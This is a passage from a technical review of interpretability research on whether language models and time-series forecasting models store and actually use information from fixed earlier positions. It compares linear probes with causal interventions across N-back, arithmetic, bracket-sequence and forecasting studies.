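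These failures are weaker evidence against the rule than the pre-registration might suggest. A starting cell is correlated with later cells on the same path, so the probe could do better on a trained model simply because that model represents the current cell more clearly, even if it doesn't store the start. In the web logs, sessions that have already had many large responses may well have more to come, in which case the count does help to predict the next token. Unlike the coin sequences, real data rarely allow a proof that a feature is useless. The results also come from one author's small models, with heavily AI-assisted code, and the author gives the surviving claim about carried-forward items roughly a 40 per cent chance of passing the next serious test.

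The failures are also consistent with the belief-state theory, which implies that the activations contain the information a model needs but doesn't imply anything about whether they contain other information. They do undermine the common inference that if a lagged value is present in the activations, the model needs it.

### What a positive or a negative result licenses

Suppose a linear probe recovers the toss from 20 steps back on new sequences, does much better than it does on an untrained network, and fails at 21 steps. If the inputs are independent, this shows that the activations contain information from exactly 20 steps back and that training made it easier to read. If the probe instead recovers which lag currently applies, this shows that the network has extracted evidence about the lag. Neither result shows that the network's prediction depends on the information, which only an intervention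 can test.

A negative result shows less, because it covers only the layers, positions and type of probe that the researcher tried. The task with the third bit would have looked like a failure to anyone who probed one layer at a time. In a transformer, a toss missing from position t − 1 may still be at position t − 20, where a later layer can read it. A recurrent network can keep the toss only in its hidden state, so a failure to read it from the complete state is stronger evidence that the network has not kept it, provided the probe was flexible and had plenty of data.

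The model's loss helps interpret a failed probe. On the binary stream with random flips, a loss clearly below 0.68 bits shows that the model has information about the lagged value, so a failed probe has missed it. If the loss stays near 1 bit and a flexible probe of the complete hidden state does no better than guessing, the model has probably not kept the lagged value.

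## Do models use the lag information that a probe can read?

The N-back task can test whether models use lag information. In this task, a model decides whether each letter matches the one N places earlier. People do worse as N grows, and they often make mistakes on lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong lag. Language models have the same two weaknesses. Because a transformer can look back at every earlier letter, its errors must come from retrieving the right letter or using it to decide, rather than from forgetting it.

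### Two explanations for the errors

Gong and Zhang suggested that attention can't single out the target, the letter N places back. On this precision account, some of the attention lands on neighbouring positions, and the model reads the wrong letter. They trained 50 transformers for each N, each with one layer, one head and no feedforward network. During training, attention gathered at the target, and accuracy at each position rose with the weight on the target. They measured how widely attention spreads by its entropy,

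H = −Σ A(i, j) log A(i, j), summed over all positions i and all j ≤ i,

which is zero if every position attends to a single position and highest if attention is uniform. As N grew, entropy rose and accuracy fell.

These are correlations, and poor training could cause both diffuse attention and low accuracy. Most of the models with more layers or heads were over 95 per cent accurate at every N, so it was unclear from the start whether the explanation applied to large language models.

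Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, argue that a model represents several recent items in overlapping ways, so the items it doesn't need distort its decision unless it suppresses them. A diverse set of pretrained language models did not solve working-memory tasks perfectly, but a two-layer transformer trained on those tasks did, so the transformer design itself isn't the obstacle. Suppressing information about the items' content improved the pretrained models' performance.

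*Unable to Forget* (2025) reports a similar pattern in retrieval tasks. In models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, accuracy fell steadily as the logarithm of the amount of interference increased, and never levelled off. But accuracy alone can't show whether a model attended to the wrong item or misread the right one.

Both accounts predict errors on lures. If the precision account is right, attention should be off target when a model errs, and sharpening it should help. The interference account instead predicts that attention should be on target even during errors, and that weakening the other letters should help more.

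### How 15 language models performed

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) later tested his and Zhang's explanation against the rival one, using 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short instruction, three solved examples and a test sequence of 24 letters, four of them lures. When a model judged a letter, the correct answer, "m" for a match or "-" for a non-match, followed every earlier letter, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. A model's score for a letter was the log-probability of "m" minus that of "-". Gong chose the threshold for a "match" answer on 200 sequences and tested each model on 1,000 others.

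He measured performance by sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the hit rate, the share of true matches that the model labels as matches. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-matches that it labels as matches. z(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. If the scores for matches and non-matches follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. With 80 per cent hits and 18 per cent false alarms, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.18) = 0.84 + 0.92 = 1.76. A model that answers "match" equally often for matches and non-matches has a d′ of 0, even if it gets most answers right by favouring "non-match".

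The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. The d′ of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At N = 2, the median model answered "match" to 79 per cent of lures one place from the target but to only 4 per cent of other non-matches. The median hit rate for true matches was about 88 per cent in the 14 models with published hit rates, so the models treated adjacent lures almost like matches.

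Hu and Lewis point out in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that a model may score low because it misunderstood the task, not because it lacks the ability. Gong therefore looked for the fixed lag that best explained each model's answers. That lag differed from N in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more, so it is unlikely that most models switched to an easier fixed lag. Models could still have followed a looser rule, such as answering "match" to any recent repeat, because N would remain the best-fitting lag as long as true matches outnumber lures.

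### Where attention goes when a model errs

Gong looked for the heads that do the task using pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that the correct answer changed. He copied the output of one head at a time from the model's run on one sequence into its run on the other. At N = 2, copying the output of the most important head alone recovered 16 to 73 per cent of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

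He then counted the top five heads as locating the target if they gave its line in the prompt at least as much attention as either neighbouring line. They located it on about 90 per cent of correctly answered matches but only about 25 per cent of correctly answered non-matches. This suggests that the heads attend to places where the current letter appears, which include the target only when there is a match.

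The precision account predicts that attention will be off target when a model misses a true match. In the median model, attention was off target on only 16 per cent of misses at N = 2, 7 per cent at N = 3 and 8 per cent at N = 4. A classifier trained to read the answer from the heads' outputs revealed two other kinds of failure in the model. On 41 to 57 per cent of misses, the heads attended to the target, but the classifier read the wrong answer from their outputs. On 27 to 43 per cent, the classifier read the right answer, but later layers lost it.

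Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-2 Large don't fit this pattern. Attention was off target on 68 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's misses at N = 2 and 51 per cent at N = 3, and the figures for GPT-2 Large were similar. Qwen2.5-14B spreads the task over more heads, so its top five heads may not show everything relevant. The criterion for on-target attention is also lenient, since the target's line needs to be only slightly ahead of its neighbours.

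In 91 to 96 per cent of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target. Gong replies that a head searching for the current letter should attend to the lure, because the letter is there, and that the mistake is to treat the lure as a match. That is plausible, but it means that the evidence against the precision account comes from missed matches. In the lure errors that both accounts set out to explain, attention is usually on the wrong item.

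### What the probes found

A model can reject a lure only if it uses the position of the repeated letter. Gong trained linear probes to tell matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter, and tested them on sequences not used in training. He compared the probes with the models' own scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen lure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

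| | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC of the models' own scores | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Median AUC of the best probe | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Lure false alarms that the probe classed as lures (median) | 95% | 86% |

The lag information was therefore present even on most trials where the model accepted a lure. It was easiest to read in the middle layers and faded towards the output.

A constant bias towards one answer can't explain the gap, because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank the trials. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample, described earlier, such a bias keeps a model's answer the same even though its scores contain the right information. But the comparison favours the probe, because Gong trained it on exactly this distinction, while a model's score must also separate matches from ordinary non-matches.

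The gap between probes and models also varies. Qwen2.5-14B's own AUC at N = 2 was 0.81, so it made some use of the information. In the GPT-2 family at N = 3, even the probes reached an AUC of only 0.84 to 0.89, and they correctly classified only 53 to 69 per cent of the lures that the model had got wrong. Gong ran the input-layer control described earlier, and the probes were at chance there, as expected. The results show that the information is present and that the models' answers reflect little of it. Gong didn't probe an untrained network, however, so the results don't establish that training made the information readable.

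### Interventions on attention and on letter content

Gong next changed the models at N = 2, 3 and 4. He excluded two cases in which performance was already close to chance, leaving 43 combinations of model and N.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Replace the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
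| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the attention of the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the other letters' content | +0.60 |
| Remove random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |

The figures for flattening attention and for removing the target's content cover only N = 2 and 3.

Gong sharpened a head's attention by dividing its scores by 0.67 before the softmax. This would raise a target's share of the weight from 75 per cent to about 84 per cent if a single lure had the rest. The effect of sharpening on d′ ranged from −0.30 to +0.30. When he changed every head at once, flattening attention worked best in 19 of 30 cases and sharpening in two.

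To weaken the other letters, he first calculated the average activation for each of the 20 letters. These averages differ along at most 19 independent directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. At every layer, he then replaced the activations h on the line of each earlier letter except the target with

h − ½(h − μ)UUᵀ,

where μ is the mean of the letter averages. This keeps every item in its place but makes it harder to tell which letter it was. Performance improved in 42 of the 43 cases. At N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate hardly changed. Qwen2.5-14B's d′ at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, well above its normal 2.42 at N = 2. When Gong repeated the milder intervention of Xiong and colleagues, which removes a single direction, the median gain was only 0.11.

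A simple formula shows why weakening the other letters could help so much. Suppose that the decision adds a signal from the target to unwanted contributions from other letters and to noise. If α is the share of the other letters' content that is removed, then

d′ = [S + (1 − α)b] / √[(1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²].

S is the gap that the target's signal creates between the average scores for matches and non-matches. The other letters change this gap by b, which is negative because lures make non-matches look like matches. They also add variance σ_D² to the scores, in addition to the variance σ_z² from other noise. With S = 3, b = −1 and both variances equal to 1, d′ is 1.41. Removing half of the other letters' content raises d′ to 2.24, and removing all of it raises d′ to 3.

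Sharpening a few heads removes only the unwanted content that those heads contribute, while other heads and layers still add more. The formula implies that complete removal should work best. In the experiments, however, half-strength removal raised d′ more than complete removal, which raised it by a median of 0.46.

### Does weakening the other letters also redirect attention?

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of a better readout from that of better attention. Each head computes its keys from the residual stream, so weakening a lure's letter also makes the lure match the current letter less closely. A head that attends to matches for the current letter should then attend to the lure less. Weakening the other letters while holding the attention weights fixed would show how much of the gain comes from the readout alone.

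The comparison with sharpening is also uneven. Gong had to specify the target in order to spare it, so this intervention is a diagnostic test, not a practical remedy. Sharpening doesn't use the target's position. It strengthens whichever position already has the highest attention score, which on most lure errors is a neighbour of the target. Adding a bonus to the target's attention score would give a closer comparison.

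Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, ran a similar experiment on a related task and reached a different conclusion about attention. Their prompts assign several values to the same variable and ask for the latest one. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values of the right variable. In a set of dialogues about changing preferences, a probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 per cent when the model returned an old one. But old values' share of the attention given to all the variable's values was also 19.4 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers, after an adjustment for prompt length.

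Guo and colleagues also tested keys separately. They took 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had failed and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments, so that the old values no longer competed with the current one and the model succeeded. Copying the old values' keys from the successful runs into the failed ones closed 49 per cent of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, while copying the current value's keys widened the gap. When the prompt asked directly for the current value, steering attention towards that value corrected most of the errors in which models gave an old value, across several model families.

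A model can therefore fail to use information that a probe can read because its attention goes to the wrong place. The two tasks aren't equivalent, since old and current values share a variable name in one, while most distractors in the N-back task, other than lures, differ from the current letter. When the model errs, its attention usually goes to the lures. Gong's results are strong evidence that models contain information about the lag that barely affects their answers, but weaker evidence that misdirected attention isn't the cause of the errors.

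His paper is also a single-author preprint about one synthetic task. It covers interventions only up to N = 4 and models only up to 14 billion parameters. Replacing the ten most important heads lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B, so a few heads explain less as models grow. Weakening the other letters helped more in larger models, which suggests the interference doesn't disappear with size.

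Guo and colleagues observed failures in much larger models but did not examine the models' internals. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about the current state of a log with 2,048 operations. It answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final state directly.

### One layer and two layers

The precision account has more support in the one-layer models for which Gong and Zhang proposed it. Even there, attending to the right position isn't enough. Suppose that a head always divides its attention between the current letter and the target in the same proportions. A linear readout then adds one number for the current letter, f, and another for the target, g. With two letters, A and B, the total score over the two kinds of match is

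[f(A) + g(A)] + [f(B) + g(B)].

The total over the two kinds of non-match, AB and BA, is

[f(A) + g(B)] + [f(B) + g(A)],

which is the same. If the letters are equally common, matches and non-matches therefore have the same average score, however precisely the head finds the target. The attention weights themselves have to change when the letters match.

Gong confirmed this in 720 trained one-layer models. When he replaced their attention with a fixed split between the current letter and the target, d′ stayed within 0.07 of zero. In the 300 models with the standard set-up, d′ had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the size of the difference in attention to the target between matches and non-matches. At N = 1, every model attended more to the target when it matched, but at N = 6 only 18 per cent did, and the rest attended less.

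These models' d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. Softmax contributes to this decline, because replacing it with a function that doesn't make positions compete for a fixed total weight raised d′ and made it fall less as N grew. Blurred positions don't explain the decline, because the target's advantage in attention score over a neighbour with the same letter did not shrink steadily with N. The advantage was 4.5 at N = 1, 6.7 at N = 5 and 3.6 at N = 6, and it had almost no correlation with false alarms on lures. Sharpening attention made the models worse at every N from 1 to 5.

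A second layer solves the problem. A first-layer head can use a fixed offset, as derived earlier, to copy the target letter to the current position. The residual stream at that position then holds both letters, and the next layer can compare them directly. With learned, sine-and-cosine or rotary positional encodings, two-layer models reached a d′ between 4.5 and 7.2 at every N, with no decline as N increased.

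Two-layer models failed with ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores steadily with distance. An attention head using ALiBi always gives a higher score to the more recent of two identical letters, so it can't pick out a target more than one place back. This doesn't explain why these models also failed at N = 1. The pretrained models have between 6 and 48 layers and don't use ALiBi, so neither ALiBi nor a depth of only two layers accounts for their errors.

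Gong also trained recurrent networks on the task. An LSTM with a 512-dimensional state solved every N from 1 to 6. With a 32-dimensional state, its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N increased, even though six letters from an alphabet of 20 take only about 26 bits to store. A selective state-space model, the type that includes Mamba, declined from 8.2 to 2.9 even with a 512-dimensional state. This is direct evidence that such models can have trouble keeping recent items in order, which the phone-book results only suggested.

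### Readable but unused information in two other tasks

The forecasters that gave the right lag but responded most to other inputs showed one mismatch between the information a model holds and the information it uses. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found another in an arithmetic task. They trained a transformer to take a number, a base and a digit position, and output the digit at that position when the number is written in that base. For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 1 is 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The obvious method is to raise the base to the power of the position, divide the number by the result, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by the base.

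The models got 99.83 per cent of answers right on new combinations of number and base. Probes on the activations at the digit-position token recovered the power of the base with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. These results seemed to show that the models used the obvious method, which computes both values, but in some cases probes did nearly as well on the untrained network.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions read from that token. They replaced the keys and values it supplied to those positions with ones from another prompt, leaving its own activations unchanged. If the answer positions read the quotient there, the answer should change whenever the other prompt has a different number, base or position. When only the number or the base differed, the answer never changed. When only the position differed, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84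 per cent of the time. The token therefore passed on the digit position but not the quotient. They didn't analyse the answer positions, where the model might still calculate a quotient.

Bracket sequences are closer to a lag task, because the model must look back a varying distance to find the opening bracket that determines the next closing one. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer, one-head transformers on sequences with 20 to 40 types of bracket. They probed for nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing a two-dimensional distance subspace had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points,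 while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by about 1 point.

The probe results are weaker than this contrast suggests. On ordinary test data, the distance probe's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with the true distances, and its R² was negative. The model did use the directions. When Sharma and colleagues removed them from the queries and keys of the second-layer head, its attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many directions they removed. The probes had been trained on activations from the last layer, so removing the directions there probably came too late to affect which tokens the head attended to.

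## Do models trained on real data track long lags?

Most of the networks described so far learned from sequences whose lag a researcher had chosen. Pretrained forecasting models, often called time-series foundation models, learn mainly from large collections of real measurements, such as electricity demand, traffic and sales. They then forecast new series without further training. Given two weeks of hourly electricity demand, such a model must infer from those numbers alone that each hour resembles the same hour a day earlier.

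Nobody has a list of the true lags in the training data, so researchers usually freeze a trained model and give it synthetic series with known rules. Very few of these rules have had a lag longer than one step.

### Probes of pretrained forecasting models

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, probed two of these models, Chronos and MOMENT, with seven kinds of synthetic series. One was a lag-one process, x(t) = φx(t − 1) + ε(t). The others were a random walk, a level shift, a trend, a change in variance, a sum of sine waves and a sine wave with an unevenly stretched time axis. At each layer, they pooled the activations into one vector and trained a linear probe to estimate the parameter that generated the series, such as φ. The probes recovered φ, the slope of a trend and the size of a level shift with low error, mostly by the second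 layer. The frequencies of the sine waves were harder to recover.

Recovering φ with a probe is weak evidence that a model tracks long lags, because φ depends only on neighbouring values. Pandey and colleagues rescaled each lag-one series to a variance of 1, so the average squared step between neighbours is 2(1 − φ). Any model that registers how jagged a series is has enough information to recover φ. The study tested no lag longer than one step, apart from the periods of the sine waves, and included no interventions on the models. The probes also did worse when two patterns appeared in the same series, as a trend and a seasonal cycle often do in real data.

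In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) looked for seasonal patterns inside a Chronos model with 710 million parameters, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrote each of the model's activation vectors as a sum of 64 features from a learned dictionary of 8,192. Mishra labelled each feature by the known property of synthetic series, such as trend, level shift or seasonality, that its activity matched best. In the last encoder layer, 1,439 features matched seasonality best, compared with 45 in a middle layer.

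Mishra then removed features one at a time while the model forecast real data from electricity transformers. All 392 removals increased the forecast error, and the largest increases came from removing features in the middle layer. Mishra concludes that the model relies on detecting abrupt changes more than on recognising periodic patterns.

The removals are weaker evidence than they seem. To remove a feature, Mishra replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation of them, minus that feature, so any flaw in the approximation counts as damage from the removal. In the last encoder layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, about 2.4. Removing more of them together, up to all 200, only changed the error from 3.59 to 3.58. The simplest explanation is that nearly all of the 2.4 came from the approximation. The seasonality label also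 covers periodic patterns in general, so the experiment doesn't test whether any feature encodes a particular period or lag.

Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, probed Toto, a model that forecasts measurements such as request latency from computer systems. They used only real series, with 1,024 steps of context, and didn't test any lag. The label closest to a lag was the sampling interval, short or medium, which determines how many steps a daily cycle takes. At one measurement a minute, for example, a day takes 1,440 steps and doesn't fit in the context.

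A linear probe for the sampling interval scored 0.77 on the pretrained Toto model, where 1 is perfect. The same probe scored 0.55 on an untrained copy of Toto and 0.49 when Mavani and colleagues shuffled the labels. The best of four models trained directly on the raw input scored 0.63. Pretraining therefore made the interval easier to read. It may not have added information, since the raw-input models learned from only 500 series and might have scored higher with more.

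They also tested whether changing the activations a probe reads changes the forecast. They trained a probe to predict how bursty the next stretch of a series would be, meaning how far it would stray from the series' usual level. They then ran the model on a calm series and blended activations from a series with a bursty future into the model's last layer. This usually raised the probe's estimate more than blending in activations from a random series did. But on average, the forecast was burstier than with the random series in fewer than half the cases. A similar exchange in MOMENT also changed the probe's output without reliably improving the forecast.

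Other edits do change forecasts. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) derived directions for concepts such as periodicity and trend from several models' activations and used them to steer the output. This shows that a direction can influence a forecast, but not that an unedited model uses it to draw on input from a particular number of steps earlier.

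### A seasonal rule with a known lag

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, came closer to a test of long lags. One of their thirteen synthetic rules is a seasonal autoregression,

s(t) = μ + ρ[s(t − k) − μ] + η(t),

where k is the length of the season, μ is the long-run mean and η is fresh noise. The model receives s with some measurement noise added. With k = 12, for example, the 11 most recent values reveal nothing about the next one, so they cannot stand in for the lagged value.

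Yang and colleagues used 131,070 synthetic series to train linear probes on nine frozen models. The probes predicted ρ, the strength of the dependency, not the lag k. Each probe's score was its correlation with the true ρ, divided by the correlation achieved by a statistical estimator that was given the form of the rule, the noise level and other settings. A linear probe on the raw values scored about zero, so a high score shows that the network itself has compared values across the lag.

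They then measured how much each model's forecast responded to ρ. They generated pairs of histories with the same noise and slightly different values of ρ, and compared the two 16-step forecasts. If a(h) is the change in the model's forecast at step h and b(h) is the change that the rule implies, each measured from its own average over the 16 steps, the response is

Σ a(h)b(h) / Σ b(h)².

Yang and colleagues average this over many pairs and divide the average by the response of an ideal forecaster that knows the rule. A score of 1 matches the ideal forecaster, and a score of 0 means the forecast doesn't change in the expected way.

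| Model | Probe score for ρ | Forecast response to ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Sundial | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Toto | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Time-MoE | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Timer-XL | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| TTM-R2 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Moirai | 0.63 | −0.01 |

Models with higher probe scores also tended to respond more (rank correlation 0.82), but every forecast responded less than the ideal forecaster's. Part of this gap may arise because the ideal forecaster is given information about each series that the models have to infer. If that information includes the length of the season, a model that has trouble finding k would also respond less.

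Even a high response would not prove that a model uses its estimate of ρ. Consider a forecaster that ignores ρ and simply repeats the last season. Raising ρ changes the history as well as the future, so this forecaster's output changes too. If the history is long and the season lasts at least 16 steps, its response to a small change in ρ is, before division by the ideal forecaster's response,

2ρ/(1 + ρ²).

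This is 0.8 when ρ = 0.5. Dividing its even average over the experiment's range of ρ by the ideal forecaster's response of about 0.85 gives a score of about 0.8, which is higher than that of any model in the table. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has estimated the strength of the dependency from one that repeats what happened a season ago.

The results for other rules show that probes can detect a quantity that the forecast doesn't use properly, and can miss one that it does use. Across seven rules and nine models, 42 of the 63 probe scores were above 0.95, but the median forecast response was only 0.46. In three models, the forecast moved the wrong way when the slope of a trend changed, although probes recovered the slope almost perfectly. TimesFM 3's probe score for the slope was only 0.37, and a nonlinear probe did no better, yet its forecast response was 1.01. The slope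 must have reached the forecast in a form or by a route that those probes missed.

Yang and colleagues also calculated, for each input, a small edit to the hidden state that would produce the correct change in the forecast. These edits worked almost perfectly. But they changed at least 1,536 numbers to control only 16 forecast values, and edits aimed at the wrong forecast change usually had an equally simple structure. The edits therefore show that the later layers could produce the right forecast, but not that the models have an unused mechanism for doing so.

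### Tests based on forecasts alone

In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 using only their inputs and forecasts. They gave each model 200 steps of a synthetic series, asked for the next 200, and used the forecast to estimate the parameter that had generated the input. For each of six patterns, they varied one parameter while keeping the noise the same, and repeated this with 50 versions of the noise.

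One pattern was a sine wave with a wavelength of 5 to 100 steps, and both models continued it well in at least some settings. If there is no noise, the last two values determine the whole future, as with the weight on a spring described earlier. A model needs more values to average out noise, but even when the wavelength is 100, it never needs the value from exactly 100 steps back.

A better test of timing was a line that alternately rises and falls by 1 per step, reversing every τ steps, with τ from 5 to 100. The slope at any time is the opposite of the slope τ steps earlier. A model can't tell from the latest few values when the next reversal will come, so it has to work out τ and how long ago the last reversal happened. Both models failed abruptly on this pattern.

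In another pattern, the series climbs until it passes a threshold and then drops to zero. TimesFM-2.5 failed here, but some settings are impossible for any forecaster. The series rises by about 0.24 per step, so if it starts at zero it takes about 208 steps to reach a threshold of 50. With thresholds of 50, 75 and 100, the 200-step context ends before the first drop and so does not show where the threshold is.

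Jander and colleagues also conclude that both models overestimate persistence, the tendency of a series to stay where it is. Part of their evidence comes from the lag-one process x(t) = φx(t − 1) + ε(t). When they estimated φ from the forecasts, the estimate was high even when the true φ was low. But the models may have forecast this process about as well as possible. The best forecast h steps ahead is φ^h times the last value, which soon becomes a flat line at zero, and both models' forecasts were close to zero for every φ except 0.98. An estimate of φ from a nearly flat line mostly measures how smooth its small fluctuations are.

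### Forecasts that copy the context

Some forecasting models seem to repeat earlier stretches of a series. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) describe how Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems by finding an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the latest one and repeating what came after it. They turned this strategy into a short algorithm that needs no training.

The algorithm takes the last D values of a context of length L and compares them with every earlier run of D values, excluding the most recent ones. If the closest match ends at step s, the forecast is

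x(L + 1) = x(s + 1), x(L + 2) = x(s + 2), and so on.

When the copied stretch reaches the end of the context, the algorithm starts again from step s + 1. Every forecast value therefore equals the value L − s steps before it, as if the series followed the rule x(t) = x(t − k) with k = L − s. This apparent lag is the distance to the best match, not a fixed parameter of the algorithm, so it can change with every new context.

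In hourly electricity demand, the best match for the last few hours will usually end a whole number of days earlier, so the forecast repeats every 24, 48 or perhaps 168 hours. In one sense the model has found the daily or weekly cycle, since the match depends on it. But the same algorithm also produces repeating forecasts for systems that have no cycle, so the forecast alone isn't enough to show that the model found one.

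Copying can work without a fixed lag, most clearly in chaotic systems. In the Lorenz system, for example, three equations determine how the current state changes, and no value depends directly on one from a fixed number of steps back. Copying still works for a while because similar states develop in similar ways at first. Zhang and Gilpin tested copying on 135 simulated chaotic systems with 512 steps of context, and it predicted them more accurately than any of the six pretrained models in their comparison. On measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits, its average error over 50 steps was 0.083, compared with 0.111 for Chronos, the best pretrained model on that task. On simulated turbulence, Moirai and Time-MoE had slightly lower errors than copying.

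Copying also improves with more context, but because the distant past supplies more examples, not because it influences the next value. The improvement is therefore not evidence of a long-range dependency. With more stretches to choose from, the best match tends to be more similar to the current one. Zhang and Gilpin show that the distance to the best match should shrink in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the context length and d is the dimension of the set of states the system visits. For a two-dimensional set, four times as much context halves the distance. Across their systems, the rate of improvement they measured had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with this prediction.

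The evidence that Chronos copies comes from its forecasts, not its activations. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads working together could do the matching, but they don't identify such heads in the model. Chronos must also do more than copy, because it beat the copying algorithm when the context was short. Zhang and Gilpin think it may continue the local trend. Other models, including TimesFM and Time-MoE, tended to drift towards the mean of the series instead of copying.

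The usual input edit changes the value at step s + 1, which changes the next forecast of both a copier and a model with a fixed lag, so it doesn't distinguish them. A more useful edit changes the D values just before step s + 1 and leaves the value at that step alone. A model with a fixed lag of k = L − s doesn't use those D values for its next forecast, so the forecast stays the same, while a copier loses its match and copies from somewhere else.

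Copying can legitimately infer a lag if the matching stretch is long enough. In the 128-symbol binary stream with random flips and a lag of 20, a stretch of five symbols has a 59 per cent chance of exactly matching the one 20 steps earlier. It also exactly matches three or four unrelated stretches by chance, so the copier often picks the wrong one. A stretch of 20 symbols agrees with the one 20 steps earlier on 18 symbols on average, and with an unrelated stretch on only 10. Comparing longer stretches adds up evidence for the lag, much as a statistical detector does.

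This method fails when the lagged value belongs to a different series. Suppose U is a series of independent coin tosses and Y repeats it 20 steps later. No stretch of Y's past helps to predict Y's next value, however closely it matches, so a forecaster has to relate Y to U. Zhang and Gilpin had every model forecast each variable separately, so their results don't show whether any of the models can find a delay between two series.

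### Distance and prediction in text

Text has long-range dependencies but usually no fixed lag. The name that determines whether the next word is "he" or "she" may be 3 or 300 words back, and a reader finds it by its meaning rather than its position. Without a true lag to test for, researchers measure how much a language model benefits, on average, from text at different distances back.

Measuring how a model's predictions improve with more context can be a misleading test of whether it tracks long lags. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) ran two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on artificial sequences in which the order of the tokens contained no information. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, still fell as the context grew. The decline looked like a power law, with exponents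 of about −1.27 and −1.34. Predictions can improve without any information in the order because more context can reveal, for example, which tokens are common.

Barenholtz therefore subtracts the benefit of seeing the same tokens in scrambled order. Let B(d) be the reduction in perplexity on a fixed stretch of upcoming text when the model sees the d tokens before it, and S(d) the reduction when it sees those tokens scrambled. The contextual persistence P(d) is how much B(d) − S(d) grows per extra token of context at distance d. On the artificial sequences, P(d) was close to zero at every distance.

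On real text, P(d) stayed positive up to about 1,000 tokens, the longest distance Barenholtz measured. Across ten collections of text and speech from six language families, it fell roughly as 1/d, with an average exponent of 1.04. If the exponent were exactly 1, the tokens 100 to 1,000 steps back would together help as much as those 10 to 100 steps back, because there are ten times as many of them and each helps a tenth as much. When he measured the benefit in log-probability instead of perplexity, the exponent was 1.18, so each tenfold range of distances contributes about a third less than the one before.

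These results are good evidence that language models use the order of text hundreds of tokens back, but they don't show which earlier token a prediction depends on. Suppose every token depended on exactly one earlier token, and the frequency of each distance d was proportional to 1/d, so that a distance of 50 was twice as common as a distance of 100. The average curve would fall as 1/d even though each dependency had a single exact lag. The curve would look the same if every token depended slightly on all the earlier ones, with a strength proportional to 1/d.

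The average curve for the binary stream has a sharp step at 20 because every symbol has the same lag. In text, the distances vary from word to word, so averaging produces a smooth decline even when the individual dependencies are very precise.

The distance d also differs slightly from the lag k, because Barenholtz predicts a stretch of text rather than one token. With d tokens of context, the earliest visible token is d steps before the first predicted token but d + 9 steps before the tenth. This difference hardly matters at 500 tokens, but it would spread a dependency at a lag of exactly 20 over several values of d.

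P(d) depends on the model as well as the text, since a dependency that the model misses doesn't improve its predictions. Barenholtz found a similar pattern with both language models, so the 1/d decline is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. P(d) was near zero for human DNA, measured with a model trained on DNA. Order may matter little in DNA at these distances, or this model may miss the dependencies that exist.

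### Long memory as a statistical property

Another approach is to test whether a series has long memory, a term with a precise meaning in statistics. A series has long memory if its autocorrelation declines so slowly that the sum over all lags is infinite. The standard example has an autocorrelation at lag m proportional to

m^(2H − 2),

where H, the Hurst exponent, lies between 0.5 and 1. With H = 0.85, the autocorrelation at lag 100 is half of what it is at lag 10. In a lag-one process with φ = 0.9, it falls by a factor of more than 10,000 over the same range.

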